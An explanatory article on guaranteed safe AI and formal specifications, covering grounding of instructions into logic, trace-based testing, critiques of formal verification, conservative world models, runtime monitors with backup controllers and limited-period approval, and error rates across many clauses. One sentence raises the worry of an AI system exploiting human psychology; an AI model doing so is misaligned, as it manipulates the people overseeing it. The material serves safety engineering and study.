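A correct formula is unusable until each of its terms is linked to something the system can measure or do, a step researchers call grounding. For example, many tools would translate the instruction "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping" as "eventually A, and after that eventually B". That structure is right, but it doesn't define A and B for the robot.

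*GinSign* fills in these terms from a list of the system's actions and objects. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model matches each phrase to an action on the list. "Deliver it to shipping" becomes `deliver`.
2. A program looks up what the action needs, in this case an item and a place, and discards everything else.
3. The model chooses from what is left. Here it picks `backpack` for the bookbag and `loading_dock` for shipping.

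On instructions from three simulated settings, GinSign and an earlier tool, Lang2LTL, both produced formulas with the right logical structure every time. The table shows how often those formulas also had the correct terms.

| Setting | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 73.6% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse | 38.8% | 95.0% |

A test that checked only the structure of formulas would have given Lang2LTL a perfect score in the warehouse, although most of its formulas referred to the wrong things. Warehouse items were especially hard to identify because people use many different names for them.

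English and colleagues point out that GinSign can't yet handle numbers or time limits, and that it assumes a fixed list of signals. It also only connects words to names, so it could correctly match "a person is near" to the arm's `near` signal but can't test whether that signal detects people.

Sometimes the list lacks the right term. *NeuroSTAR* applied its system, in which several models work toward a common formula, to Virginia's driving laws, after having a language model list 352 basic terms. One law on aggressive driving covers several kinds of behavior, including speeding and following too closely. The resulting formula was just "always, the car is not driving aggressively", with "driving aggressively" as a single undefined term. The formula is a reasonable summary of the law, but it leaves out everything someone would need to decide whether a driver broke it. Distances and speeds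 often disappeared in the same way. The paper describes missing terms as the main limitation in this test.

### Testing formulas on histories of behavior

A history of signals, often called a trace, can come from a simulator or a recording of a real machine. A program can check whether the history satisfies a formula, and a person can judge whether the behavior is acceptable. This works like testing a program specification with input–output pairs.

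The Virginia laws show why such a test is useful. The sections averaged 273 words, compared with 9 for the robot instructions in a common benchmark. When four generators first translated each text, all their formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the driving laws. The laws had no trusted formalizations to compare with, and the developers found it too slow to compare such long texts with formulas directly.

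For each formula, a program found one short history that violated it, and reviewers from the team decided whether the behavior in that history also broke the law. They decided that it did for 89 of 106 laws (83.9%). In the other 17 cases, a majority of reviewers were not sure that the behavior broke the law, which suggests that the formula was too strict.

This test can't reveal that a formula is too permissive, because it uses only histories that the formula rejects. The developers acknowledge that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be correct. An example they present as a success shows why. The law requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", and to remain there until it has passed. The formula, in simplified form, requires that whenever an emergency vehicle is approaching, the car eventually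 stops at the side of the road and stays there until the vehicle is no longer approaching.

This formula has the same two problems as the arm rule. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and "until" can be satisfied immediately. A driver could block an ambulance, wait for it to squeeze past, then stop at the roadside for a moment. By then the ambulance is no longer approaching, so the driver has satisfied the formula.

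To catch this, testers need histories of bad behavior that the formula might accept. They can produce these by making a simulated driver react too late, stop too briefly or stop in the wrong place. Recordings are more realistic, but they rarely include dangerous behavior, and they contain only what the sensors detected. A simulation tracks every person's exact position, so it can show what happens when the arm's sensor misses someone, but only if its designers included such failures.

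### The case against guarantees

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly accept that a formula can match the text it formalizes. They doubt that the formula's terms can match the world closely enough, or that any text can cover what people care about.

Andrew Dickson makes the most detailed case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that engineers have no exact symbolic description of the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software of the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

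Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

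Dickson also doubts that some harms can be defined. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and better sensors and models would not settle whether a specification against misinformation should forbid it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

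Young raises a different objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. One result is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This result alone is weak evidence against verifying particular systems, because solvers routinely handle many practical problems of this type and engineers can often choose designs that are easier to verify.

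### Conservative models and narrow domains

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees with the critics that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Such a model also needs less data about the starting conditions.

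Ammann also rejects the idea that the only options are certainty and mere estimates. Dickson describes supporters of the approach as hoping for zero failure rates, but the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also allows limits on the probability of failure.

Such a limit can explicitly account for the arm's sensor missing people, but it depends on an estimate of how often that happens. Suppose the specification is about people's actual positions, and the world model assumes that the sensor misses at most one in 10,000 people who come near. If the controller always stops the arm when the sensor detects someone, the verifier can prove that the chance of breaking the rule is at most 1 in 10,000 per approach. At that rate, 50 approaches a day would lead to about one failure every 200 days. But the sensor's miss rate has to be measured, and the estimate may be wrong for people in dark clothes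 or after dust has settled on the lens. The rate may also change if workers come to trust the arm and walk closer to it, just as drivers might adapt to autonomous cars.

A conservative model can also be useless. If it allows a person to appear anywhere at any time, only an arm that never moves can be proved safe. One commenter on Ammann's essay calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this type are feasible. Another asks how anyone could make a conservative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. The essay's examples, such as temperatures and a table-tennis robot, don't show how to do either. Ammann notes that even for the robot, nobody has proved a limit on the model's error.

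Supporters also suggest choosing problems that people can specify. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, who works on provably safe systems, argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones for verification. Omohundro focuses on protecting infrastructure, for example by proving that hardware doesn't leak secret keys. Another reader objects that Dickson criticizes a more ambitious goal than some supporters have proposed. Those supporters want DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating the human body.

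Narrowing the rule this way makes its terms easier to connect to the world, because a machine can compare a DNA sequence with a list. But the rule then covers less of what people care about, since a new pathogen won't be on the list. A participant in the same discussion gives a software example. It is feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but much harder to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in another computer on the internet, because the specification would have to describe everything that could go wrong elsewhere.

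### Monitoring the model while the system runs

Engineers can also watch for signs that the world model is wrong by using a runtime monitor, which compares sensor measurements with what the model allows. If the arm takes 0.18 seconds to stop when the model allows at most 0.15, the monitor can switch the arm to a slower, simpler controller.

Ammann describes a design that also makes the proof easier. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simple backup can bring it to a safe state. The verifier only has to prove that, over the next few steps, the backup could still take over in time, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again.

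The guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues define depend on the world model, so a monitor is useful for testing whether that model still fits. The critic who called the claims about models "risible" considers monitoring an excellent idea but argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless, which is true only of an unconditional guarantee.

A monitor that relies on the arm's sensor can't detect a person the sensor misses, because the readings look the same as those from an empty room, which the model allows, so the monitor needs a second source of information. The backup also needs a safe state to go to. A robot arm can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and disconnecting part of a power grid may endanger people who depend on it.

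None of these replies shows that a specification covers what people care about. The ARIA program treats this partly as a social question. According to Ammann, specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk, and the people affected should have a say in those choices. The program is interested in ways for groups to deliberate about them and in mathematical methods for combining preferences. In the factory, workers might want the arm to stop when they are two meters away, while managers might prefer half a meter, and a proof can't determine who is right.

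### Two hundred clauses

A real machine needs many rules. Suppose its specification has 200 clauses, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent. On average, four clauses would be wrong, and the chance that all 200 are right would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%.

| Chance that each clause is right | Chance that all 200 are right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.8% | 4 |
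| 99% | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.02 |

To have a 95% chance of being entirely right, the specification needs an error rate of about one in 3,900 clauses. The translation studies with real requirements reported error rates of more than one in ten, although they used older models and no further checks. If reviewers find and correct nine out of ten wrong clauses in the first row, the average number of wrong clauses falls to 0.4, and the chance that all 200 are right rises to 67%.

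The calculation gives every error equal weight. A clause that stops the arm slightly too early wastes some factory time, while one that lets it reverse into a person can cause an injury. Frequent unnecessary stops can also be dangerous if workers respond by switching off the safety system. Other clauses may limit the damage from an error. For example, a general speed limit makes a faulty stopping rule less harmful.

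Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because many clauses share terms. In an extreme case, all 200 clauses depend on one definition of "near", which has a 98% chance of being right, and nothing else can go wrong. The average number of wrong clauses is still four, but there is a 98% chance that all are right and a 2% chance that all are wrong. Shared definitions therefore deserve more review than individual clauses.

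Even if every clause is right, two of them may conflict. Andresel and colleagues use a solver to test whether a set of formulas can all be true together, and to show which ones clash if they can't. This catches direct contradictions, but it can miss conflicts that arise only in some situations. Suppose one clause requires the arm to stop when a person is near, and another requires it to keep moving while it carries molten metal. The solver finds no contradiction, because both clauses hold if nobody comes near while the arm is carrying metal. To find the conflict, engineers have to test whether the arm can obey both clauses whatever people do.

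The calculation also covers only the clauses somebody wrote. If nobody thought of a rule about hands pinned under the arm, the specification can have 200 correct clauses and still allow that injury.
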